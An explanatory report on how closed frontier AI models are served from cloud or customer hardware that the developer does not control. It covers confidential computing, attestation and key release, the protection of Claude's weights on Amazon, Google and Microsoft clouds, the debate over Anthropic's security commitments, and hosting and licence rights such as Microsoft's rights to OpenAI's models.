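# Serving closed frontier AI models from hardware the developer does not control

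## Who holds the weights, the keys and the machine

The developer of a closed AI model sells access to the model but keeps the model itself secret. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer their strongest models this way. Ordinarily, a customer sends text over the internet to a model running on computers the developer controls, and gets an answer back. Some customers instead want the model to run inside a cloud they already pay for, in their own data centre, or on a network with no link to the outside. The developer then has to put the model, its most valuable file, on a machine that belongs to someone else. The main technical way to keep the model secret there is confidential computing, a set of hardware features that protect data from a machine's operator while the machine processes it.

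### Weights, and why a copy is final

The file holds the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. To run the model, a computer combines the input with these numbers, layer by layer, to produce an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

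A thief would want the weights more than any other file, according to the research institute RAND (2024), because they contain the result of all the money, data and research that went into training. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the architecture, which is the arrangement of the model's layers. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), and the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

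Once a readable copy of the weights gets out, the developer can no longer control it. Writing about terrorist misuse in *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026) says that the developer of a hosted model can update, restrict or withdraw it and can see who is using it, while a downloaded model "cannot be recalled". Hadley is writing about open-weight models, which developers publish on purpose, but a stolen copy runs just as well. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that users can remove a downloaded model's safety features by training it further, but that the risk comes mostly from well-resourced actors because the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to serve. This limit offers little protection here, since a host with a large number of AI chips is a well-resourced actor.

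Few such losses are on public record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its time was "irreversibly leaked", and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The two counts are compatible if a leak by someone with permitted access isn't a theft, though the distinction hardly matters to a developer choosing a host.

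### Four roles, three arrangements

Every case involves four roles: the developer trained the model, the host physically possesses the machine, the operator administers the machine's software, and the user sends the prompts and reads the answers. One company can fill several of these roles, and much of the difficulty depends on which company fills which role. Pattern Labs and Anthropic work with three parties (model owner, data owner and service provider), but they note that a provider may rent out bare machines, on which the developer runs its own software, or sell a finished inference service such as Amazon Bedrock. The provider is the host in both cases, but the operator, who controls the logs and settings and can restart the machine, may differ.

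In a partner's cloud, the host is a large company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and the users are its customers, who have no physical access to the hardware. At a customer's own site with a connection, the customer is both host and user, so the people with the most to gain from a free copy of the model may also have physical access to the server. The developer can still use the connection to check the machine before releasing a key and to collect usage records. An air-gapped site has no such connection, so every safeguard that depends on a live exchange with the developer has to work another way or be dropped.

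### How confidential computing works

Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or on a wire. As the security writer Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, it does not protect data that a processor is working on. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of the processor designed to protect data during that work.

The usual form for AI work is the confidential virtual machine (CVM), a whole virtual computer inside a TEE. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that the processor gives each CVM its own temporary key. An encryption engine in the memory controller, on the processor die, encrypts whatever the CVM writes to its private memory and decrypts it when the CVM reads it back. The hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into many virtual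 ones, never has the key, so an administrator who dumps the memory gets ciphertext. However, the protected area includes a full operating system, and a serious bug anywhere in it can expose everything inside.

Large models run on GPUs, which are separate devices, so the protection has to stretch across the cable. It also can't start at the GPU. The program that serves the model runs on the CPU and handles both the prompt and the weights there, as Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains. On Nvidia's hardware, the driver inside the CVM and a controller on the GPU agree on a shared secret at start-up and derive a set of keys from it. Data then crosses through a buffer in ordinary memory, where the host can watch it go by in encrypted form. The GPU decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory, which a hardware firewall closes to the host. (Nvidia's Hopper chips leave that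 memory itself unencrypted and Blackwell chips encrypt it, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025).)

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the whole 16-megabyte window of control registers on an H100, a Hopper GPU. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned values, and Nvidia has not published what most of its registers do. The contents of commands sent to the GPU were encrypted, but some of the bookkeeping data around them was not. The design is therefore sound in outline, but outsiders can check only part of it.

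None of this would help if the host could load a doctored program into the CVM. The machine therefore measures each piece of firmware and software it loads by computing a cryptographic fingerprint, which changes if the code changes. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, a document of the internet standards body IETF, describes a layered process in which code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel, and so on upwards, so that no layer measures itself.

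A fingerprint is of little use unless a party the developer trusts, in this case the chip maker, has signed it. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each GPU at manufacture. The GPU derives a second key from its fused secret and its firmware measurements, and uses that second key to sign its reports. A chain of five certificates leads from the signing key to Nvidia's root certificate. A verifier checks the chain against its own copy of the root, so that a tampered driver can't substitute another. It asks an Nvidia online service whether any certificate has been revoked, then compares the GPU's measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes. Intel and AMD anchor reports about the CVM in the same way. The signed report is the attestation, which the developer, or a service it trusts, checks remotely.

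Attestation shows that a genuine chip is running software with a particular fingerprint, but not that the software is trustworthy. To establish that, somebody has to read the source code and confirm that the program with that fingerprint was compiled from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend, among other options, a build process that lets each party compile the program itself and get an identical file.

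The last piece is key release. The developer encrypts the weights beforehand, and a key broker releases the decryption key only after checking the attestation. Birkholz and colleagues give a nearly identical example, in which a manufacturer wants to hide a machine-learning model from attackers who may include the customer that bought the device.

### From the developer's store to the first answer

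Following one set of weights through the reference design in *Confidential Inference Systems*, on Nvidia hardware, shows who could read them at each point.

1. Training ends and the weights sit unencrypted in the developer's store. Staff with access can read them, and so can anyone who breaks in. Only a developer that also trains inside a TEE avoids this.
2. The developer encrypts the weights and copies them to storage at the host. The host can duplicate the file but can't read it. It can also keep the duplicate for years, in case the key leaks or the cipher falls.
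3. The host starts a CVM from a program image that contains no secrets, and the hardware measures it. The CVM checks the GPU's attestation and sets up the encrypted channel. Nothing readable is on the machine yet.
4. The CVM sends the key broker its own attestation, with a freshly made public key inside. The broker checks the report, encrypts the weights' key with that public key and sends it back. The host carries the message but can't open it. Whoever controls the broker, however, can decrypt any copy of the file.
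5. The CVM decrypts the weights. Software inside the CVM can now read them. The host sees ciphertext in the memory chips.
6. The CVM encrypts the weights again for the trip to the GPU, and the GPU decrypts them into its protected memory. Code running on the GPU inside the boundary can read them.
7. A prompt arrives, the GPU computes, and the answer goes out. The weights stay where they are. The prompt is another matter: if the provider ends the encrypted connection outside the TEE, the provider can read it.

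Step 4 deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. The convenient choice is the cloud provider's own key service, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the provider has physical and network access to that service and could use it to decrypt the weights. A thief who took over the developer's administrator account on that cloud could do the same with one edit to the access policy. The developer can instead run the broker on its own machines, but must then build it securely and expose it to a network. Alternatively, the key can be kept inside the TEE, as RAND's two highest security levels require.

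*Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced that customers of one Google confidential computing product can now have Intel verify the attestation before keys are released. This takes the checking away from the cloud company but doesn't by itself change who holds the key.

### Why the weights must be readable somewhere

Multiplying a prompt by weights under ordinary encryption gives noise, so the unencrypted values have to exist somewhere inside the chip while the model runs. The protections described above are meant to make that place small and hard to reach.

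Homomorphic encryption avoids this problem, at least in theory. It lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result that only the key holder can open. In 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for AI inference, but it has since become much faster. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Themis, their open-source system for this kind of inference, to run an encrypted 128-token prompt through Llama-3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion weights, in 366.4 seconds on one H100. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for the same model and prompt length on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight.

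That is still a long time for a model to read about a hundred words, before it has written any. Without encryption, the same pass takes about two trillion operations, which an H100 can do in roughly a hundredth of a second, so encryption makes it roughly ten thousand times slower on one chip. Closed frontier models can be a hundred or more times larger than this one.

The bigger problem for the developer is that these systems hide the prompt from the server but leave the weights unencrypted on it. Fan and colleagues state that they do not protect the weights. A developer facing an untrusted host needs the weights encrypted, and the prompt too if the user wants privacy. Every multiplication of prompt by weight then involves two encrypted numbers. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) notes that this takes substantially more computation than multiplying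 an encrypted number by a plain one.

*FAME* (Xu, Kannan and Prasanna, 2025) addresses this case, in which a model owner uploads an encrypted model to someone else's cloud. It reports that a CPU takes tens of seconds to multiply two encrypted 64×64 matrices, which are far smaller than those in Llama-3-8B. It describes this as about 1,000 times slower than normal, which seems low, since a modern processor multiplies unencrypted matrices of that size in well under a millisecond. The paper's specialised chip design ran 221 times faster than CPUs on average, but even so, nobody is going to serve a frontier model this way soon.

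Confidential computing reduces speed very little by comparison. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a throughput loss of about 1 to 3% in well-configured systems and 30 to 40% in badly configured ones. They measured only speed and assumed the security works. They also work for a company in the confidential-computing business, but the gap between a few per cent and a factor of thousands is too large for bias to explain.

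### Three promises

Vendors tend to sell confidential computing as a general benefit, but Cohere's *Security Model* describes a single aim: no party in the chain, including Cohere, should be able to read a customer's prompts or the answers during inference. This aim, called prompt privacy here, protects the user from the developer, the operator and the host.

Weight secrecy protects the developer from the host. It uses the same hardware as user data protection, so a sales pitch can easily conflate the two. Fortanix's *Building Confidential Inference Systems* offers to secure "both AI model IP and sensitive data", and Lugani and Narjala recommend one Google product for "sensitive models, or private prompts". A system can provide either protection without the other. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat them as independent aims that need separate designs, and a buyer who hears that a deployment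 is "confidential" should ask whether it protects the developer's weights, the user's data or both.

Control over use is the developer's ability to enforce its usage policy, notice abuse and cut off a user. Confidential computing doesn't provide this, because a host that never learns the weights can still send the model any request. RAND also treats misuse through legitimate access separately from theft. Attestation can help a little, because the developer can build a misuse filter into the measured program and refuse the key to any machine that runs without it. The filter can block a request without human involvement, but investigating a pattern of requests requires a person to see records. Strict prompt privacy forbids this, so a developer that promises a customer complete privacy gives up much of its ability to see what that customer does.

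### What to ask of each case

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is supposed to be secure even against an owner with physical access to the machine, but Schneier observes that an attack called TEE.fail broke the protections of Intel, AMD and Nvidia with a small device in a memory slot. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes holding the weights in dedicated hardware where "TEE-level security is insufficient", such as in highly sensitive national security settings.

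The key holders include the people who run the broker, those who may edit its policy or restore its backups, and those who may order any of these people to act.

The host can always stop the model by cutting the power, and Gu and colleagues note that confidential computing does not guarantee availability. The developer can refuse a key to prevent the next start, but this does not stop a machine that is already running, because it has the weights in memory and needs nothing more from the broker.

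And who sees the traffic? If the answer is only the customer, the usage policy rests on the customer's word.

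## Claude on Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds

Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, so when Claude runs on hardware that Anthropic doesn't control, the host is usually a large cloud company. Customers pose little risk to Anthropic because they never touch the servers. The cloud company poses a greater risk because it owns the building and employs the technicians, and Google also sells a rival model.

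### Who operates Claude on each cloud

Bedrock is the AI service of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* explains that AWS runs the software that serves Claude on Bedrock and is also the data processor, the company that handles prompts and answers on the customer's behalf. Inference happens in an account that belongs to Bedrock. AWS's December 2025 post *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* says that AWS keeps model providers out of that account so that they can't see customers' data. This helps protect customers' privacy, but it leaves Anthropic's weights in an account that Anthropic can't enter.

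Claude Platform on AWS, a second route to Claude on the same cloud, opened in May 2026. Anthropic operates the service, while AWS supplies the login, access controls and bill. AWS (2026) describes customer data as processed "outside the AWS security boundary". This boundary is administrative, since Anthropic runs the model and stores the customer's content on AWS infrastructure for any workspace created since 18 September 2026. (For older workspaces, it may do some of the work elsewhere.) Amazon is still the host and could still open the server, but Anthropic now controls the software.

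Google Cloud also offers both kinds, which it labels "Google managed" and "Anthropic managed". *Claude at scale on Google Cloud* (Larbi and Nardini, 2026) describes the Google-managed service, in which Google provisions the machines, balances the load and handles failures. If a customer picks the global option, Google may move a request from a full American region to a European one. The European region must then have its own copy of the weights, so the global option increases the number of places from which the weights could leak. Larbi and Nardini list many security controls, including network perimeters, access rules and regional limits on data, but these all protect the customer's data rather than the weights.

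Microsoft offers Claude through Microsoft Foundry, either "hosted on Azure", which uses Microsoft's infrastructure, or "hosted on Anthropic". Anthropic operates Claude under both options. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that the Azure option became generally available in June 2026, and Microsoft says it runs on Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra systems.

| Route | Host | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon |
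| Claude Platform on AWS | Amazon, with possible exceptions for older workspaces | Anthropic |
| Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | Google |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic-managed | Google's page doesn't specify | Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Azure | Microsoft | Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic, on infrastructure it may own or rent | Anthropic |

According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, the Azure option offers only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, so customers who want Fable or Mythos, the most capable families, have to use the Anthropic-hosted option. The Google-run service does carry Fable models, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* gives the aim of offering the same models through both Foundry options over time, so the difference looks more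 like a matter of schedule than a judgement about whose data centres are safer.

### What Nitro keeps out

AWS has published a good deal about Nitro, the platform beneath all its current rented machines. On an ordinary cloud server, whoever administers the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine on it, but AWS has removed that access from its own staff. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) describes separate cards that handle storage and networking, a small hypervisor with no shell or remote login, and a security chip that protects the firmware.

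AWS states in its Nitro documentation that nobody can log in to a host or read the memory of a customer's machine. Staff do maintenance through a short list of logged commands, none of which returns customer data. Because of this restriction, engineers can't examine a rare bug on the production machine and have to reproduce it with the customer on separate test hardware. In 2024, AWS said the protection also covers instances with Nvidia GPUs and with its own Trainium and Inferentia AI chips (AWSInsider, 2024).

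AWS engaged the British security firm NCC Group in late 2022 to review Nitro's architecture. The following May, *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) announced that NCC had found no gaps in the design that would undermine AWS's seven claims. The claims, listed in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* (Liguori), cover logins, administrative commands, stored data, network traffic, authentication, logging and the software that hosts may run. None covers a person who opens a server's case. An architecture review also can't establish that every server in every data centre matches the design.

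Nitro's published protections mostly guard against individuals. AWS says hosts run only tested and signed software and that no employee can put code on them directly, which would stop a rogue technician. But AWS writes, signs and deploys that software, so the company could in principle ship a version that behaves differently.

In 2026 AWS added the Nitro Isolation Engine, a component that keeps virtual machines apart. According to Wilson, it comes with 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof covering, among other things, that no information passes between virtual machines without authorisation. This is much better evidence than a consultant's opinion, but its scope is narrower. The proof concerns other tenants on the same machine and assumes that the hardware behaves as specified, which an attacker could prevent by physically tampering with it.

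AWS offers memory encryption to protect against physical attacks. AWS's *Confidential computing* described it as an additional defence "at the memory interface level", and AWS now encrypts memory on all instances with recent Graviton, AMD and Intel CPUs. But while a model is running, its weights are mostly in the AI chip's memory, which these descriptions don't mention. On the largest AI chips, that memory is inside the chip package, where it is harder to tap than a module in a socket, but what AWS has published doesn't support a stronger claim about its security. Wilson's slides say the Nitro security chip protects against physical attacks but don't explain how. They also say that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust".

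### Mantle and the weights

Nitro protects whatever a customer runs on AWS. AWS built Mantle, its inference software for Bedrock, on top of Nitro. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* confirms that all Bedrock models, including Claude, now run on Mantle.

In the December 2025 post, AWS engineer Anthony Liguori promises "zero operator access". Mantle has no remote shell or serial console, and it accepts only software updates with a verified signature. The promise concerns customer data, meaning prompts and answers. Liguori mentions model weights only once, when he writes that the services that handle them and run inference are backed by signed measurements from NitroTPM, a security module in the Nitro system. A Mantle machine can therefore produce evidence of which software it loaded.

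How useful that is to Anthropic depends on who checks the evidence and whether anyone withholds the decryption key when the check fails. AWS doesn't address either point in the post, or say who holds the key. In the Nvidia arrangement, the chip maker signs the report and the host is a separate company. Here AWS is the host, and its subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs the Nitro cards, so a report from AWS's own module about AWS's own server is weak evidence if AWS is the party under suspicion.

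AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* makes the boldest claim with the least support. Amy Herzog, AWS's chief information security officer, wrote the post the day before Claude Fable 5 returned to Bedrock in 2026. She credited Mantle with "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights" but gave no mechanism, test or comparison to support this, and the rest of the post is about guardrails against misuse. For now, the claim rests on her word, though she is in a position to know.

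### Did Anthropic promise to keep out its own hosts?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) ties safety measures to how capable its models are. One tier, the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the cloud deployments broke this commitment. He had sent Anthropic a version a month or two earlier, and Zach Stein-Perlman had raised the point on LessWrong before that.

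The argument starts from the policy's list of attackers, which includes "corporate espionage teams" without exempting those of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Claude is available in many cloud regions, so the weights must be in many ordinary data centres. A senior executive at one of these companies could order a team to take them, and that team could alter the access logs or redirect a new Claude instance to a machine it had prepared. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had cameras on the servers or access logs the host couldn't tamper with. With unlimited physical access, a competent team could extract the weights "without too much difficulty". If this is right, Anthropic was not protected against one of the attackers its own policy listed.

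Habryka's complaint was that the deployments were inconsistent with Anthropic's written policy. Habryka didn't call them reckless, and had long considered the policy's security commitments unrealistically aggressive.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments and that "cloud environments are no different". He declined to discuss specific partnerships. Habryka then asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights, even with an executive's backing. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that a policy update on 14 May 2025 had addressed this by excluding sophisticated insiders. This differs from his first reply, which sounds like a claim that the protections work against cloud companies, because it puts this attacker outside what the policy promises to protect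 against.

The argument then depended on who counted as an "insider". The policy classes insiders as sophisticated if they have standing access to "systems that process model weights", or can ask for temporary access. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, took the term to include people at partner companies, and cited a CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) definition of insider threats that seemed to support this. Habryka took it to mean Anthropic's own staff, as did the people Habryka had consulted. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights.

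Authorised access to the weights, however, is narrower than access to the systems that process them. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had had the narrower idea in mind, and could not find out why the policy was worded as it was. This concession weakened the defence. If the exclusion covers everyone who can reach the machines, it covers cloud executives but also a great many other people. One commenter noted that criminals typically get in by hacking an insider and using that person's access, so a standard that excludes so many people can't offer much protection against criminals either. If the exclusion covers only people with permission to handle the weights, an executive without permission is an ordinary attacker, whom Anthropic had promised to keep out.

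The policy seems to have been written with partners in mind. A chatbot answer that Habryka posted in the thread quotes a clause requiring Anthropic to document how models meet the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". This is consistent with Clinton's first reply and hard to reconcile with the idea that a partner's executives don't count.

The policy also excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop novel attacks. Anthropic could have argued that the cloud companies are among them, but its staff didn't do so in the thread. Habryka argued that there must be more than ten organisations as capable as Amazon or Google. This is probably the weakest step in his argument, since it would be hard to list the world's ten most capable non-state attackers without including any of the three cloud companies.

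### Would the theft work?

Defenders of Anthropic also disputed the technical half of Habryka's argument. In the earlier exchange, one commenter said the weights ran in a locked-down TEE, with a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device that stores keys) releasing keys only as needed, inside data centres that already guard against insiders. The same cloud companies run Top Secret systems for the US government. On this view, Habryka had identified who might steal the weights and why, but not which security control would fail. It was fair to ask for specifics, but the commenter's description was based on how such systems usually work, and Anthropic had not confirmed it.

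A commenter on Habryka's post cited AWS's Nitro system, arguing that AWS staff have no administrative bypass, that NCC had reviewed the design, and that being near a server does not by itself give someone access to its data. These points hold for a lone employee, but Habryka was describing theft by an executive with a team, time and the power to change procedures. Neither the seven claims that NCC reviewed nor the Mantle post covers that case. A reply in the thread said that attackers with unlimited hardware access have a very long record of success. The TEE.fail attack supports that general point, but nobody in the thread demonstrated an attack on a machine that serves Claude.

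Habryka also drew on the 2025 design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, writing that most of its recommendations were not standard practice in data centres and that its framing and timing suggested Anthropic's hosts fell short of them. This inference is reasonable but weakly supported, because the paper proposes a design and does not audit any cloud. A developer may describe an ideal arrangement because its partners lack it or because it is building it with them.

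Habryka put the point about Microsoft in a postscript because of low confidence in it, and it has held up less well. Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic had just announced their partnership, and Habryka guessed that the weights were now going to many Microsoft data centres, whose security was "generally known" to be worse than that of Google's or Amazon's. The post cites no evidence for the comparison. Anthropic has since identified the original Foundry preview as the Anthropic-hosted option, so the weights probably did not go to Azure servers until the following year.

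Motive was also disputed. In a Twitter exchange that Habryka copied into the thread, Max Hodak called the scenario absurd because it would be a felony, executives would go to prison, and the damage to Microsoft would exceed any gain. Habryka answered that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests for a smaller prize. Habryka estimated a chance of about 50% that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft, and about 6% that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. These are one person's guesses, but both sides could accept that the theft was unlikely. Karnofsky's main worry at that level of capability was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and a host that would probably never steal is good enough for that purpose. That assurance isn't what the policy's text promised, and Karnofsky agreed to push for clearer wording in the next version.

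Anthropic later rewrote much more of the policy than one definition. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet. The old policy tied each level of capability to required security measures, and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. The new one moves away from such firm commitments. Whether Anthropic breached the policy in 2025 now matters mainly for deciding how far to believe such documents. The cloud providers have the same physical access to the servers as before.

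### What Anthropic could check for itself

The design paper is more useful as a list of what a developer needs from a cloud provider it doesn't trust: encrypted delivery of the weights, a key broker outside the provider's control, an attestation signed by a party the developer has reason to trust, and a measured program that the developer can match to source code.

These conditions are hardest to meet on Bedrock, because AWS is the host, the operator and the maker of the module that signs the measurements. Anthropic may well have negotiated its own checks, but any such checks are private, so outsiders have to rely on the word of AWS and Anthropic, which both have an interest in saying the conditions are met.

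Anthropic has more options on the services it operates itself. AWS sells instance attestation to all its customers, so on Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic could have its own broker release keys only to machines that pass its check, though Amazon would still sign the attestation. On Azure, the GPUs come from Nvidia, which can attest to its own chips independently of Microsoft. That is closer to what the paper proposes. But neither company's launch announcement for Claude on Azure mentions confidential computing, so customers can't tell from them whether Anthropic uses it there.

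## What Microsoft and other partners may do with the models they host

Encryption can't keep weights secret from a host if the developer has already agreed to hand them over. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud, and holds a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property. The most natural reading of the companies' published terms is that the licence covers the weights until the end of 2032.

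### Five rights a host may have

An agreement to host a model can include any of five rights.

- The right to host allows the partner to store the weights and run them for users. An encrypted file is enough for this if a key broker releases the key only to a TEE, so nobody at the partner has to be able to read the weights.
- The right to inspect allows the partner's staff to read the weights, the architecture or the code that runs the model.
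- The right to modify or distil allows the partner to train the weights further, or to train another model on the original's answers (distillation). Distillation can work from the answers alone, so encrypting the weights doesn't prevent it.
- The right to keep a copy after termination allows the partner to hold on to the weights, and perhaps to go on running them, when the agreement ends.
- The right to sublicense allows the partner to pass some of its own rights to another company, such as a subsidiary or subcontractor. A cloud that only sells a model's answers gives its customers no rights over the weights.

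A developer that grants a partner the right to host its model can still try to keep the weights secret from that partner, unless it also grants the right to inspect the model.

### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and OpenAI announced that it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies. OpenAI's charter describes AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In September 2020 Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model. Other customers could send prompts to GPT-3 through OpenAI's service, but Microsoft had rights to the model itself. OpenAI later stated on its website that Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached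 AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would make that decision early.

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to Microsoft's summary of the terms (Microsoft, 2025), its rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032 and now include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", which the summary does not define. Its rights to OpenAI's research last through 2030 or until an independent panel of experts verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first.

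The companies state that Microsoft keeps its rights to the model weights. They define research as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, and they exclude model architecture, weights, inference code, fine-tuning code, and data centre hardware and software from that definition. They end the same sentence by stating that Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights", and OpenAI (2025) published the same wording. The exclusions seem to be there so that Microsoft's rights to the weights don't expire early along with its rights to the research. Without the end of the sentence, the list could be misread to mean that Microsoft doesn't get the weights, and Fortune did report that Microsoft would lack access to the weights and core architecture of at least some models.

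Models that OpenAI builds only for internal use are the one exception, because the companies count them as research. Microsoft therefore appears to have rights even to OpenAI's unreleased models for now, but it loses them by the end of 2030 at the latest. After that, OpenAI could keep a model from Microsoft by never selling it.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that AWS became the exclusive third-party cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents, and that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. In a joint statement with OpenAI the same day, Microsoft said that its terms had not changed. According to the statement, Microsoft's licence was still exclusive, and the contract's definition of AGI, which the statement didn't give, was the same. Azure would still host all "stateless"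 requests to OpenAI's models, in which the service carries nothing over from one request to the next, including any that came through Amazon.

Two months later, on 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud, although they will appear first on Azure unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share through 2030, up to a total that PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts at $38 billion. The announcement doesn't mention weights, research rights or the expert panel, so the October terms on those points presumably still apply.

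The end of exclusivity will probably lead to more copies of the weights. While Azure hosted all the stateless requests, the weights used for them could stay in Microsoft's data centres. Any other cloud that serves the same models needs its own copy, and OpenAI can now grant another partner rights as broad as Microsoft's.

A declaration of AGI once put the whole licence at risk, but it now has much less effect. Under the October terms, it would still have ended Microsoft's exclusivity and, once the panel had verified it, OpenAI's revenue payments. The April amendment ended the exclusivity and made the payments independent of OpenAI's technical progress. The remaining published consequences are that Microsoft would lose its research rights early and would no longer have to keep any AGI it develops with OpenAI's IP within certain thresholds of computing power. In October 2025 the companies described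 these thresholds as much larger than the systems then used to train leading models, so the limit may not have constrained Microsoft much.

### Can Microsoft change the models or keep them?

Microsoft can probably modify the weights, because its rights cover fine-tuning code (software for training an existing model further), which would be of little use if it could not fine-tune. The thresholds also imply that Microsoft is allowed to build its own models with OpenAI's IP.

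Two days after the amendment, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors on an earnings call that the company had a frontier model "royalty free, with all the IP rights" until 2032, and that "we fully plan to exploit it" (Microsoft, 2026). He also described Microsoft as "innovating on OpenAI IP" to improve its products and cut costs. This is only weak evidence that Microsoft modified the models. His two examples were searching a company's documents in several steps and fitting the amount of reasoning to the request, and Microsoft could have achieved both with new software around an unchanged model. The companies haven't stated whether Microsoft may distil OpenAI's models.

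They also haven't stated what happens to Microsoft's copies, or to any models Microsoft has trained from OpenAI's weights, when the licence ends. The models of 2026 will probably have little commercial value by then, but the licence covers new models up to its last day, and those could be as valuable as anything OpenAI sells.

More of the contract may become public when OpenAI sells shares on the stock market, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects in 2027.

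### Apple and Gemini

Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that Apple would base the next generation of its foundation models on Google's Gemini models, under a multi-year agreement. Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple devices and on Private Cloud Compute, its server system. Apple designs the chips in those servers, writes their operating system and administers them. If Gemini-based weights run there, no company independent of Apple signs the attestation.

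Apple built Private Cloud Compute to keep users' requests secret even from its own staff, and it publishes the system's software so that outside researchers can check this. This design doesn't protect Google's weights from Apple, because Apple writes the software that loads them, so Google has to rely mainly on the contract for that protection.

The announcement doesn't make clear which rights Apple has, because a model "based on" Gemini could be made in several ways. Google might train a custom model and deliver the finished weights, in which case Apple would need little more than the right to host them. Apple might instead train Gemini's weights further, or distil a large Gemini model into smaller ones that fit on a phone. The announcement also doesn't give an end date or specify what Apple must delete. If Gemini-based models run on iPhones, every iPhone owner becomes a host, although a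 model small enough for a phone would give away far less than a frontier model.

### Anthropic's agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026, before its planned initial public offering. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), an amended version shows that Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the computing capacity, but it pays only as the companies deliver it. Together, the sums make up about a third of the roughly $800 billion in computing commitments that *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts in the filing.

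The cloud providers also invest in Anthropic. Rijo (2026) reports from the filing's 33 exhibits that Amazon's stake may not exceed 12% and that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets (*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Microsoft committed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

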